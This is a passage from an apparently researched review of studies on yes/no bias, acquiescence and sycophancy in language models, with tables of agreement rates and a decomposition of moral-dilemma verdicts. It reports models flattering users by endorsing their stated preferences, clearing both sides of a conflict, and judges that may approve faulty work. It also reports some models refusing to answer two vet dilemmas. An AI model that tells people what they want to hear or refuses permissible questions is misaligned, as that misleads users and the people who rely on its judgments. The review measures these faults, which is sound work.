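- "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?"
- "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

In English, all five models said "no" to the plain yes-or-no question 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral version. This is the opposite of acquiescence, which would lead a model to call more clauses valid when the question suggests that they are. When the question was "Do you disagree?", where "no" accepts the claim, four of the five still said "no" more often than they had chosen the second option. Braun concludes that the models are biased towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The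 German and Polish results showed no clear pattern across models.

But the "disagree" result depends on an odd comparison. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option in 2,915 of 3,394 neutral English questions and the second in 479. To be consistent, it would have had to answer "no" to "Do you disagree?" 2,915 times. It did so 1,390 times, which is more than 479 but less than half of 2,915.

Braun's counts allow a more direct test. "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" are opposite questions, so a consistent model's "yes" rates for the two add up to 100%, and any excess is acquiescence bias. All figures are rounded percentages for English.

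| Model | Chose the first option, neutral question | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Excess of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 67 | 59 | +26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80 | 42 | 78 | +20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88 | 75 | 53 | +28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 38 | 92 | +30 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 42 | 57 | −2 |

On this measure, four of the five models said "yes" too often, and only GPT-4o was close to consistent. The excess ranged from 7 to 62 points across all five models in Polish, and from −15 to +34 in German. So the data don't support a general bias towards "no".

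The five models don't show acquiescence either, since all of them accepted the claim less often under both "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" than in the neutral version. But the neutral version was a poor baseline, because its first option was always the one that later became "yes". On the neutral version of a task with 1,246 clauses, half of which limited a party's liability, Llama 3.1 8B answered "Cap" rather than "Uncapped" for all but five. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 86% with "Do you agree?". Much of this model's shift towards "no" therefore corrected a bias towards the first option or its label.

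Primacy could also explain the excess of "yes", because the instruction always listed "Yes" before "No". Another possible cause is that a model overlooked the "dis" in "disagree". It would then answer "yes" to both questions at similar rates, as Llama 3.1 8B did. Braun tested only one prompt for each phrasing and used only legal texts, so the effect sizes may differ for other questions.

Braun is more convincing on the wording of earlier tests. Tjuatja and colleagues found no human-like pattern in their 2023 study, but they had turned choices into yes-or-no questions by adding phrases such as "don't you agree" or "wouldn't you say". A "yes" to such a negative question can be ambiguous, and the negative form also changes people's answers. In Braun's English data, every model answered "yes" 4 to 8 points more often to "Don't you agree?" than to "Do you agree?" That is close to the whole human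 acquiescence effect of about 10 points.

### Models that lean in opposite directions

Questions with known answers don't require a neutral baseline. In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova used two sets of roughly 2,000 questions in which "yes" was correct half the time. One set asked about general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The other gave a sentence of context first, such as that Chao is making Yan's job easier, and then asked whether Chao is helping Yan. Bhatt and Ivanova tested 16 open-weight models from four families, eight base and eight instruction-tuned.

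All four model families answered "yes" too often on the general-knowledge questions. Three of the four answered "no" too often when the questions came with context. Adding an instruction and two solved examples reversed the direction of the bias again for some families. Instruction-tuned models were less biased on average than their base versions.

Bhatt and Ivanova tried to remove the bias by subtracting the probability the models gave "yes" and "no" without a question. In three of four conditions, this reversed the bias. The subtraction should have removed it if the models simply favored one word regardless of the question, so the bias therefore depends on the questions as well as the word. Because "yes" always meant accepting what the question described, the study can't separate a bias toward one of the words from acquiescence.

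Models differ in the same way on rating scales, which don't use the words "yes" and "no". In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire with ordinary statements, such as "I worry about things", and reversed ones, such as "I keep my cool". Among 20,993 people, those who agreed more with the ordinary neuroticism statements tended to agree less with the reversed ones (correlation −0.82). Across the models, the correlation was +0.68, so models that rated one set highly tended to rate the other highly too.

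Meyer and colleagues use such a correlation, $\rho$, to estimate the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias, which they calculate as $(1+\rho)/2$. For neuroticism, the share is 84% for models and 9% for people, and the other four traits gave similar results. The models' share is high partly because they hardly differed in the traits themselves, so it doesn't mean that their bias was nine times as large as people's. Across the personality and risk questionnaires on which Meyer and colleagues could compare the two kinds of item, absolute bias averaged 0.48 for open-weight models, 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.09 for the average person.

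Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, whereas human respondents lean towards agreement on average. The models' bias declined only weakly with parameter count, and removing the reversed statements that contained a "not" left the correlations almost unchanged, so neither size nor negation explains it. Switching models could therefore reverse the direction of the bias, so a fixed correction borrowed from human surveys would not work.

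### "Right?" and "maybe?"

None of these experiments included a user with an opinion. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) introduced the user's opinion in small steps, testing 106 models released over about four years. Each model answered questions about 20 personal decisions between two defensible options. Half were matters of taste, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and half were more serious, such as which job offer to take.

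For each decision, the user asked neutrally ("Is Luna the better choice?"), sought confirmation ("Luna is the better choice, right?") or sounded unsure ("Luna is the better choice, maybe?"). Parikh asked the same about Willow in separate conversations, so that averaging cancels any preference for one name. The models had to answer only "yes" or "no", and Parikh ran each question four times. Many models say "no" to decline to choose, so Parikh counted only the "yes" answers.

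The whole set ran in three wordings:

| Wording of the neutral question | "Yes" to the neutral question | "Yes" to "right?" | "Yes" to "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after the user has named both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

In the first wording, "maybe?" drew 27.3 points more agreement than "right?", and 103 of 106 models differed in that direction. The difference was 29.6 points when the user named both options and 20.6 points for "Should I go with Luna?".

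The neutral column also gives evidence about acquiescence, although Parikh doesn't use it that way. Luna and Willow can't both be the better choice, so a model that agreed regardless would say "yes" more than 50% of the time. The average over all models was 48%, or 31% with both options in view. Models varied widely, as Meyer and colleagues also found. In the first wording, GPT-3.5 Turbo said "yes" to 91% of the neutral questions, Claude Sonnet 5 to 84% and Claude Opus 4.8 to 1%. Some models therefore tend to agree with plain questions, but this isn't typical.

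Adding "maybe?" brought average agreement above 50%. Some of this agreement may be consistent, since Luna might be the better choice and so might Willow. Asking "Should I go with Luna?" reduces this problem because a user could reasonably go with either name. With that question, "maybe?" raised agreement by only 3.6 points over the neutral wording, while "right?" lowered it by 17. The gap between the two comes mostly from lower agreement with a confident claim.

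That reluctance has grown over time. In the first wording, GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more with "right?" than with the neutral question, GPT-4.1 agreed 16 points less, and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less. Among Claude models, the effect went from +7 points for Claude 3 Haiku to −39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The effect also went from positive to negative in Gemini, Grok and Qwen models, but not in DeepSeek models. Within the six families, the correlation between release order and the effect of "right?" was −0.50. The decline wasn't steady, and many of the early positive effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

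The trend across model generations changes with the wording of the neutral question. When the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?", models of every generation agreed less with the "right?" version than with the neutral one, and release order no longer predicted the effect. When the neutral question named both options, the trend was weaker and depended heavily on the GPT family.

Parikh traces this to the level of agreement with the neutral question. When a new wording raised that level by 10 points within a model, agreement with "right?" rose by only about 6, so the difference between them fell by about 4. In the first wording, GPT-3.5 Turbo already agreed with the neutral question 91% of the time, which left little room for "right?" to raise agreement, and it reached 95%. When the user named both options, the neutral rate dropped to 56%, and "right?" raised it to 85%. The sign of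 the effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the neutral wording. The comparison between "maybe?" and "right?" is more reliable because the two sentences differ by a single word.

### The word "yes" and the user's view

Asking about both options cancels a habit of saying "yes" if the habit raises agreement equally in the neutral and "right?" versions, but not if it gets stronger after "right?". To test whether it does, Parikh asked 102 of the models to answer "A" or "B" instead, with each letter standing for "yes" half the time.

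With lettered answers, most of the extra agreement that "right?" had produced in some models disappeared. The effect fell from +32 to +4 points in MythoMax, from +24 to +6 in Phi-4, and from +16 to 0 in Qwen 2.5 72B, which suggests that the earlier effect in these models was mostly a bias toward the word "yes". The effect stayed negative in 48 of the 49 models where it had been clearly negative, and the average moved from −7.1 to −11.2. Poor handling of the lettered format could also have weakened the effects in the older models, but it would not explain why the average moved further from zero.

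Parikh tested whether the newer models are reluctant to agree because they notice that the user wants agreement. In the test, the user says, "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", which makes what the user wants to hear at least as clear as "right?" does. Agreement rose by an average of 24 points over the neutral question, and it rose in 105 of 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna was 28 points less likely to agree after "right?" and 48 points more likely to agree after "I've settled on it".

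When the user was only "leaning toward" Luna, 15 of the 17 models that resisted "right?" still agreed at least as often as in the neutral version. This counts against the explanation that models say "yes" to a settled choice because there is no point in arguing. Parikh concludes that the models react to how the sentence is constructed, though the experiment can't distinguish a learned reaction to "right?" from a judgment that happens to coincide with it.

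The 24 points fit the definition of sycophancy better than anything else in the study, since the final question stays the same and only the user's view is added. It is less clear whether the agreement is a fault, because a cat owner's preference for the name Luna is a good reason to think that Luna is the better choice for that owner.

### What training adds

Parikh ran the first wording on each of the checkpoints published by four open-weight model families. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Developers start with a base model and train it on example conversations, then on preference data, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Not every family published a checkpoint for each stage.

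| Model | "Maybe?" minus "right?": base → final | Effect of a stated preference: base → final |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −3 → +13 | +19 → +36 |
| OLMo 3 7B | +5 → +10 | −1 → +18 |
| Tulu 3 8B | −4 → +22 | +2 → +24 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0 → +28 | +17 → +31 |

All four final models showed a detectable gap between "maybe?" and "right?", but none of the base models did. In the three families with intermediate checkpoints, the gap was already there after training on example conversations, so preference data can't be its only source. A stated preference moved two of the base models by 17 and 19 points, so learning to continue text can also produce some of this agreement. The sharpest later increase was in OLMo 3.1 32B, where the effect of a stated preference rose from 19 to 42 points after training on preference data.

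Recent commercial models are reluctant to confirm questions ending in "right?", but none of the checkpoints showed this reluctance. The commercial developers may have added a training step that the open recipes lack. OpenAI changed its training after a GPT-4o update in April 2025 proved too sycophantic, but Parikh's data can't show whether that change caused the reluctance.

### Telling both sides that they did nothing wrong

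A user's preference is a much worse basis for judging a quarrel. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the writer of each post not at fault. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each post from the other person's side, then asked eleven models to judge both versions in separate conversations, answering only with the forum's abbreviations for "at fault" or "not at fault".

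On average, the models told each side it was not at fault in 48% of the conflicts, which Cheng and colleagues call moral sycophancy. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama 3 8B.

Part of the 48% rate probably has other causes. A model answering each version at random would clear both sides in 25% of the conflicts, so some of the rate could be noise. The instruction also named "not at fault" last every time, so recency or a label bias could add to the rate, as could leniency. Huang (2026) argues in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* that verdict, word and position are similarly confounded in yes-or-no questions about moral dilemmas. Only a preference that remains after balancing all of these would count as verdict attachment, a pull towards the affirmative verdict itself.

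Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the model was no longer judging the user. If the models were siding with the user, this should have lowered the rate a lot. It fell only from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 64% for Llama 3 8B, and it stayed about the same for Llama 3.3 70B. When GPT-4o could answer at length, the share of conflicts in which it offered emotional validation to both sides fell much further, from 69% to 29%. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since there is less reason to comfort someone who isn't there. Still, the comparison suggests that the user's presence affects the tone of an answer more than its verdict.

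The rewritten stories are another weakness. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student project by Wang from January 2026, found that 52% of them had lost important details. If the rewriting removes what the person did wrong, "not at fault" may be the right answer. Restricting the test to faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 points, but it remained substantial.

A smaller experiment isolates the social part better. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) told Llama 3 8B that it was a friend having a casual conversation, and had the user assert an opinion, for example that cats are better than dogs, or its opposite. Across seven topics, the model agreed with the two opposite opinions 93% of the time on average. When the prompt left out the friend framing and the words "I think", and asked for a yes or no on the same statements, agreement fell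 to 5%. Neither acquiescence nor a constant pull towards "yes" can explain this drop.

Agreement was also only 2% when the prompt cast the model as an expert assessing what "a user claims". This prompt still attributed the opinion to a user, so the friendly role seems to have mattered more than the user's view alone. Buchan had chosen the seven topics because the model agreed with both sides under the friendly prompt, which somewhat exaggerates the contrast. The result also comes from one small model.

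Newer commercial models still clear both sides, at rates that depend on how people access them. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the Reddit test with 1,000 conflicts, both on the companies' chat websites and through their programming interfaces. DeepSeek V4 Flash told both sides that they were not at fault in 82.3% of conflicts through the programming interface and 43.0% on the website. ChatGPT 5.3's rate was instead 24.2 points higher on the website. The companies add their own instructions on these sites, which may account for the differences, though Klem and Peters couldn't confirm this. Developers usually run LLM judges through the programming interface, so its figures are more relevant to the risk that judges will approve faulty work.

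## Yes-or-no verdicts on moral dilemmas

When a model clears both sides of a quarrel, it has been given two different stories, so some of the contradiction may come from the rewriting. A cleaner test keeps the story and changes only the question. For example, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. One question is whether you leave the meeting to help, and the other is whether you stay in the meeting rather than help. These two questions form a flip pair.

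This example comes from *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, a 404 Media news article about an experiment with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked these models either to advise someone facing a dilemma or to answer as a study participant would, and compared their answers with people's.

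The first study described in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide, and nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

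In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than people, but mostly when altruism required no action. 404 Media reports that the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it meant doing something, and 99% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

The second study had 474 participants (490 in the preprint). Cheung and colleagues reworded the moral dilemmas so that choosing the same act meant answering "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. People's decisions stayed fairly stable, but most of the models tended to answer "no", so their advice could change with the wording. According to the preprint, GPT-4o was the exception.

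A third study, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts adapted from the same Reddit forum as Cheng and colleagues' stories. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people. In the four models, it ranged from 9.8 points, about twice the human gap, to 33.7 points.

According to 404 Media, one question in each pair is whether the writer is in the wrong for doing something, and the other is whether the writer is in the wrong for not doing it. If that is accurate, answering "no" to both could be consistent, since both choices may be acceptable. But people could also have answered "no" to both for that reason, and their gap was small.

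A lean towards "no" is the opposite of acquiescence, so a model with this lean is not copying a familiar human habit.

### Doing nothing and saying "no"

Omission bias is a preference for leaving things as they are, while a yes-no bias is a preference for one of the two answers regardless of what it means. They are easy to confuse because "no" usually means doing nothing.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a test of omission bias from 218 scenarios. In one of them, a friend could euthanize a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend waits for your instruction, and the question is whether you will tell the friend to do it. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless you step in, and the question is whether you will stop the friend. Lee and colleagues count "no" to both as omission bias, because it means doing nothing each time, although the deer lives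 in the first version and dies in the second.

A model that always says "no" would get the same score. Two more questions would tell the biases apart:

| Situation | Question | Model drawn to inaction | Model drawn to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend waits for you | Will you have your friend euthanize the deer? | No | No |
| Friend will act unless stopped | Will you stop your friend? | No | No |
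| Friend waits for you | Will you leave the deer alone? | Yes | No |
| Friend will act unless stopped | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Yes | No |

Lee and colleagues asked only the first two kinds of question. Their rates of omission bias, which ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, could therefore include substantial yes-no bias. Cheung and colleagues avoided this problem in their second study by changing the phrasing while keeping the physical act the same, and they found both omission bias and yes-no bias.

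### Chatbot training as the likely source

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed strong omission and yes-no biases, but the pretrained base model and Centaur, a version further trained on data from psychology experiments, showed neither. The Centaur comparison is the most useful because it shows that the biases come from something about chatbot training rather than from further training in general.

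Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour. He concluded that collecting people's ratings of a model's answers is not enough to detect or prevent these biases. That is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of the ratings, because chatbot training also includes example conversations. In Parikh's checkpoints, the gap between "right?" and "maybe?" had already appeared at the example-conversation stage. The evidence also comes from only one model family.

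The lack of bias in the pretrained model doesn't mean that it judged the dilemmas better, either, since random answers would show none.

### Separating word, place and verdict

Cheung and colleagues showed that the wording of a question changes the verdict, but rewording can't show which feature of the answer is responsible. Suppose the prompt asks "Do you approve?" and ends with "Answer yes or no". A model that answers "yes" affirms the question, uses the word "yes" and picks the first option. Changing "approve" to "oppose" reverses the stance that "yes" expresses, but "yes" is still the affirmative answer and still comes first. An excess of "yes" or "no" could therefore come from the affirmation or denial, the word itself or the option order. Braun had attributed a similar excess in legal questions to the word "no", but had no test that could rule out option order.

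Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates the components of this bias. The study used 20 dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues' materials, 19 of them word for word. It tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. It ran 1.35 million trials, mostly in July and August 2026, each in a fresh conversation. Several Claude configurations refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results use the other 18.

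Huang varied three features of the question:

- **Polarity:** the verb is "approve" or "oppose", and the rest of the prompt stays the same.
- **Order:** the instruction offers "yes or no" or "no or yes".
- **Label:** the model answers with a letter, and "A" stands for "yes" in half of the versions and for "no" in the other half.

With letters, this gives eight versions of each question. Let $Y$ be 1 when the answer affirms the question and −1 when it rejects it, whichever letter the model used. Let $V$ be 1 for "approve" and −1 for "oppose", $G$ be 1 when "A" means "yes" and −1 when it means "no", and $O$ be 1 when the affirmative option comes first and −1 when it comes last. Averaging over the eight versions gives

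$$\text{verdict attachment} = E[Y], \quad \text{stance} = E[VY], \quad \text{label bias} = E[GY], \quad \text{order bias} = E[OY]$$

A model that always picks "A" affirms the question in half of the versions and rejects it in the other half. Its verdict attachment, stance and order bias are therefore 0, and its label bias is 1. Likewise, a model that always picks the first option has an order bias of 1 and scores 0 on the other three measures. A model gets a positive verdict attachment only if it affirms too many questions under both verbs, both letters and both orders.

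GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning is the clearest case. Huang's figures imply that it affirmed that it approved of the act in 57% of answers and that it opposed the same act in 85%. Its stance is the difference between the two rates, −0.28, a mild lean against the acts. Its verdict attachment is the amount by which their sum exceeds 100%, +0.42.

Without letter labels on the options, the experiment can isolate the effect of option order but not the effect of the answer word. "Yes" always affirms the question, so a single number combines any bias toward the word "yes" or "no" with any preference for the verdict that word expresses.

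### A stance from ratings

Huang also measured each model's stance without asking a yes-or-no question. The models rated how morally acceptable an act was, for example from 0 to 10, and separately rated the alternative. The stance $\theta$ is the difference between the two ratings, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

Each stance is the average rating across several versions of the question. The versions used two scales (up to 10 or up to 100) and three wordings, which asked whether the act was acceptable, was right or should happen. High numbers meant approval in half of the versions and disapproval in the other half, so a tendency to give high numbers cancels out.

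The ratings differed clearly between dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.95 on a dilemma named after Robin Hood and +0.54 on one about killing a tyrant. Changing the form of the rating question typically moved a dilemma's $\theta$ by only 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration, whereas the largest yes-no bias was 0.91.

### How a yes-or-no audit ranks the models

The simplest audit changes only the verb and always offers "yes or no". Huang calls the resulting excess of "yes" answers the apparent bias, which is the same measure as in the table of Braun's models. In the table below, the two columns after the apparent bias add up to it. A negative place effect means a tendency to choose the option that comes last.

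| Model, without reasoning | Apparent bias | Word and verdict together | Place | Verdict attachment, with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 said "no" about 95% of the time, whether the question was if it approved or if it opposed. Offering "no or yes" instead brought this down to about 74%, so part of the problem was recency, since "no" normally comes last. The rest was mostly the word. With letters, the model showed hardly any attachment to the affirmative or negative verdict, although it did have a label bias of 0.40. (The letter results cover only 11 dilemmas, because many of this model's answers were not in a usable format.)

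Luna looks almost unbiased on this audit, even if the auditor also balances the order of the words, which leaves a bias of −0.03 for Luna and −0.70 for Sonnet 4.5. When the models answer with letters, Luna is the more biased of the two. A developer might choose Luna because of the audit and then have it approve or block actions by returning "A" or "B". Luna would affirm too often, and swapping the letters or their order wouldn't help, because the excess affirmations don't depend on either.

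The audit is wrong only about that use, though. For a system that asks "Do you approve?" and accepts "yes" or "no", the first column is the relevant one.

Huang describes Luna's verdict attachment as hidden beneath the near-zero yes-no result, which suggests that a pull towards the word "no" cancels it. Another of Huang's tests doesn't fit that explanation well. When the labels were the Chinese words for "yes" and "no", Luna's verdict attachment was +0.36 and its pull between the two words was only 0.02. English words may behave differently, or the attachment may arise only when the model has to translate its verdict into a code.

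The attachment also depends on the pair of verbs. Huang repeated the experiment with three configurations, but rewrote the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters and from +0.38 to +0.07 with the labels "1" and "2", and neither lower figure is distinguishable from zero. Its yes-or-no answers now leaned towards "no", at −0.29 instead of −0.03. Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed, from −0.91 to −0.96.

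One explanation is that "approve" and "oppose" are not exact opposites. Someone torn about a dilemma might agree to both out of ambivalence rather than bias. So +0.42 shows that Luna answers this pair of questions inconsistently, but it is weaker evidence that Luna has a general habit of affirming.

Huang found similar attachments in other models, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning scored between +0.21 and +0.31 with letters, numbers, plus and minus signs, and Chinese words as labels. Sonnet 5 scored +0.26 with letters and +0.25 with numbers, but −0.10 with plus and minus signs. An attachment to the verdict itself should not change direction when the labels change.

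### Why a small bias can mean an easy question

The bias behind these averages varies widely between dilemmas. When a model strongly prefers one course of action, it chooses that course under both wordings, so the bias is close to zero. When it has little preference, the two wordings can produce very different answers.

Huang describes this with two parameters. When a feature such as the word "yes" varies between the two versions of a flip pair, the probabilities $p_+$ and $p_-$ of choosing a course of action are

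$$p_\pm = \sigma\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The susceptibility $m$ is the size of the push, in the same units as the stance. The parameter $s$ describes decisiveness, and a smaller $s$ means that even a slight preference settles the answer. With $m/s = 0.7$, the same model produces these results:

| Strength of the stance, $\theta/s$ | $p_+$ | $p_-$ | Bias |
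|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

This model's measured bias would be 0.07 if it were tested only on dilemmas in the fourth row and 0.34 if it were tested only on ties.

GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was near a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so the word "yes" had many chances to sway its verdict. But the fitted $m$ was only −0.03 (between −0.12 and +0.09), which is fairly good evidence that the words "yes" and "no" themselves have little effect on this model.

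Gemini 3 Flash was near a tie on only three dilemmas. Its average bias from word and verdict together was −0.06, but the fitted $m/s$ of −1.2 implies a bias of about −0.53 at a tie. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range that extends almost to zero, so we can safely conclude only that these dilemmas were too easy for Gemini 3 Flash to reveal much about its bias.

Lee and colleagues' results fit the same pattern. To select difficult scenarios, they had a model answer as a follower of each of five moral philosophies, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and kept the scenarios on which these personas disagreed. On average, the eight tested models answered "no" to both questions in 30% of the selected scenarios and about 12% of a sample of the rejected ones.

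The formula has been tested once on new material. Huang used the fit for Claude Haiku 4.5 to predict the model's biases on ten new dilemmas, and fixed the predictions before scoring the yes-or-no answers. The predicted bias from word and verdict was −0.44, and the measured bias was −0.49. For place, the predicted bias was −0.37 and the measured bias was −0.32.

The formula's predictions for individual dilemmas correlated with the results at only 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for position, so its averages were right partly because errors cancelled out. For position, reusing the average from the old dilemmas would have been more accurate. The formula is more useful as a warning about easy questions than for calculating the bias on a new set of dilemmas.

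### What reasoning changed

Reasoning before answering is the closest thing a model has to making more effort. If these biases came from a lack of effort, reasoning should reduce them. It did in some models:

| Model and reasoning setting | Median reasoning tokens | Apparent bias without reasoning | Apparent bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, budget of 8,000 tokens | 476 | −0.91 | −0.22 |
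| Claude Haiku 4.5, budget of 8,000 tokens | 639 | −0.74 | −0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | 191 | −0.32 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum | 656 | −0.27 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high | 229 | +0.01 | +0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 65 | −0.08 | −0.09 |

The three largest improvements are substantial. In Sonnet 4.6, reasoning reduced the pull towards the last option from −0.13 to −0.02, but the effect of word and verdict stayed about the same (−0.15 and −0.16). GPT-5.4 mini got worse, but more effort can't explain that, because its bias was smaller at the high setting (+0.11) than at the low one (+0.19).

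Luna's apparent bias didn't change, but its verdict attachment on questions with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.32 at the low setting and +0.22 at the high one. Huang takes this as an improvement that a yes-or-no audit would miss. But part of the contrast may arise because reasoning had less opportunity to change the yes-or-no answers. At the high setting, Luna skipped reasoning on 62% of the yes-or-no questions and only 21% of the questions with letters.

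A reasoning setting is generally a poor guide to how much a model reasons. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls, and with a budget of 8,000 tokens it typically used seven tokens. Researchers who report only the setting could easily conclude that reasoning doesn't help when the model hardly reasoned at all.

Some of the improvement may also come from models reaching clearer verdicts rather than from being less swayed by the wording. In Haiku 4.5, reasoning cut the fitted susceptibility to the word from 0.42 to 0.17, but $s$ fell by about the same proportion. The ratio $m/s$, which determines the bias at a tie, therefore went only from 1.1 to 1.2 in size. By this estimate, Haiku would lean towards "no" on an evenly balanced dilemma by about 0.50 without reasoning and 0.54 with it. The average bias fell because fewer dilemmas remained close to a tie. The pull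 towards the last option, by contrast, dropped by about half even at a tie.

This is mixed evidence for satisficing theory. Reasoning made more difference here than in Ahnert and colleagues' surveys, where it didn't make answers more stable. But a respondent who stops satisficing should rely less on the default on hard questions too, and Haiku apparently didn't rely less on its default word on those questions.

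### Answers in the model's own words

If the answer format causes the bias, letting the model answer in free text might avoid it. Huang asked the models to say in their own words what they would do, without using "yes", "no" or a letter. Two other models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then read each of the 23,035 answers and recorded which course of action, if any, the model had chosen. The answers came from 21 of the 23 configurations, because the test didn't include Haiku 4.5.

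The models rarely hedged. Both readers found a clear choice in 97.5% of the answers. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether an answer made a choice at all. The readers are themselves LLM judges, so they could have reintroduced the same biases, but listing the two courses of action in the opposite order or giving them neutral labels reversed none of the choices they recorded.

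Huang also read 120 of the hardest answers without seeing the readers' decisions. Where both Huang and a reader saw a clear choice, they agreed in all but one case. Overall, though, Huang agreed with the Anthropic reader on only 88% of these answers and with the OpenAI reader on 78%. Most of the disagreements were again about whether the answer made a choice. A system that relies on this method would need a way to handle unclear answers, such as passing them to a person.

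For each configuration, Huang correlated the free-text choices with $\theta$ across dilemmas. The median correlation was 0.87, and the lowest was 0.77, for Luna without reasoning. The yes-or-no answers also had a median correlation of 0.87 once Huang had balanced the verbs and the order.

Free text is therefore most useful when a developer wants to ask only once, because with enough repetitions a balanced set of yes-or-no questions ranks the dilemmas about equally well. A correlation also can't detect a bias that shifts every dilemma's score by the same amount. If a model favoured inaction in both its free-text answers and its ratings, the two could agree closely and both be inaccurate.

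### How far the results reach

The 20 dilemmas come from published research, and the models may well have seen them in training. Prior exposure is a smaller problem for comparing two wordings of one dilemma than for measuring the models' stances. But Huang didn't vary the stories, and real requests to a judge are less familiar and contain more irrelevant detail.

The sample of eighteen dilemmas is also small. Repeating a question thousands of times makes the estimate for that dilemma precise, but it adds no information about other dilemmas. In Huang's simulation, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time on average. The effects in Sonnet 4.5 and Luna are many times larger than this could explain, but the smaller effects in other models are less certain.

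The stance $\theta$ is a useful reference because it doesn't come from a yes-or-no question, but it still comes from the model's own answers. It can show that a model contradicts its own ratings, but not that the ratings are right. On a dilemma about Rwanda, for example, Gemini 3 Flash gave the act a stance of +0.99, while the models averaged −0.67. Both stances were stable across wordings. Gemini's explanations weighed the consequences, while the other models' put more weight on moral rules.

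These results may change over time, even under the same model name. Huang put the same questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning, in June and again in August 2026. The order effect shrank by about half, from −0.18 to −0.09, while the yes-no contrast was −0.27 both times.

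## Choosing between two moral outcomes

Researchers can avoid the words "yes" and "no" by describing two outcomes and asking which is better. This removes any answer-word bias or verdict attachment, but each outcome still needs a label and a position in the prompt. In one well-known study, these labels and positions produced some of the models' apparent moral values.

The study used the Moral Machine, an online experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues that collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the participant chooses who dies. People tended to spare humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old.

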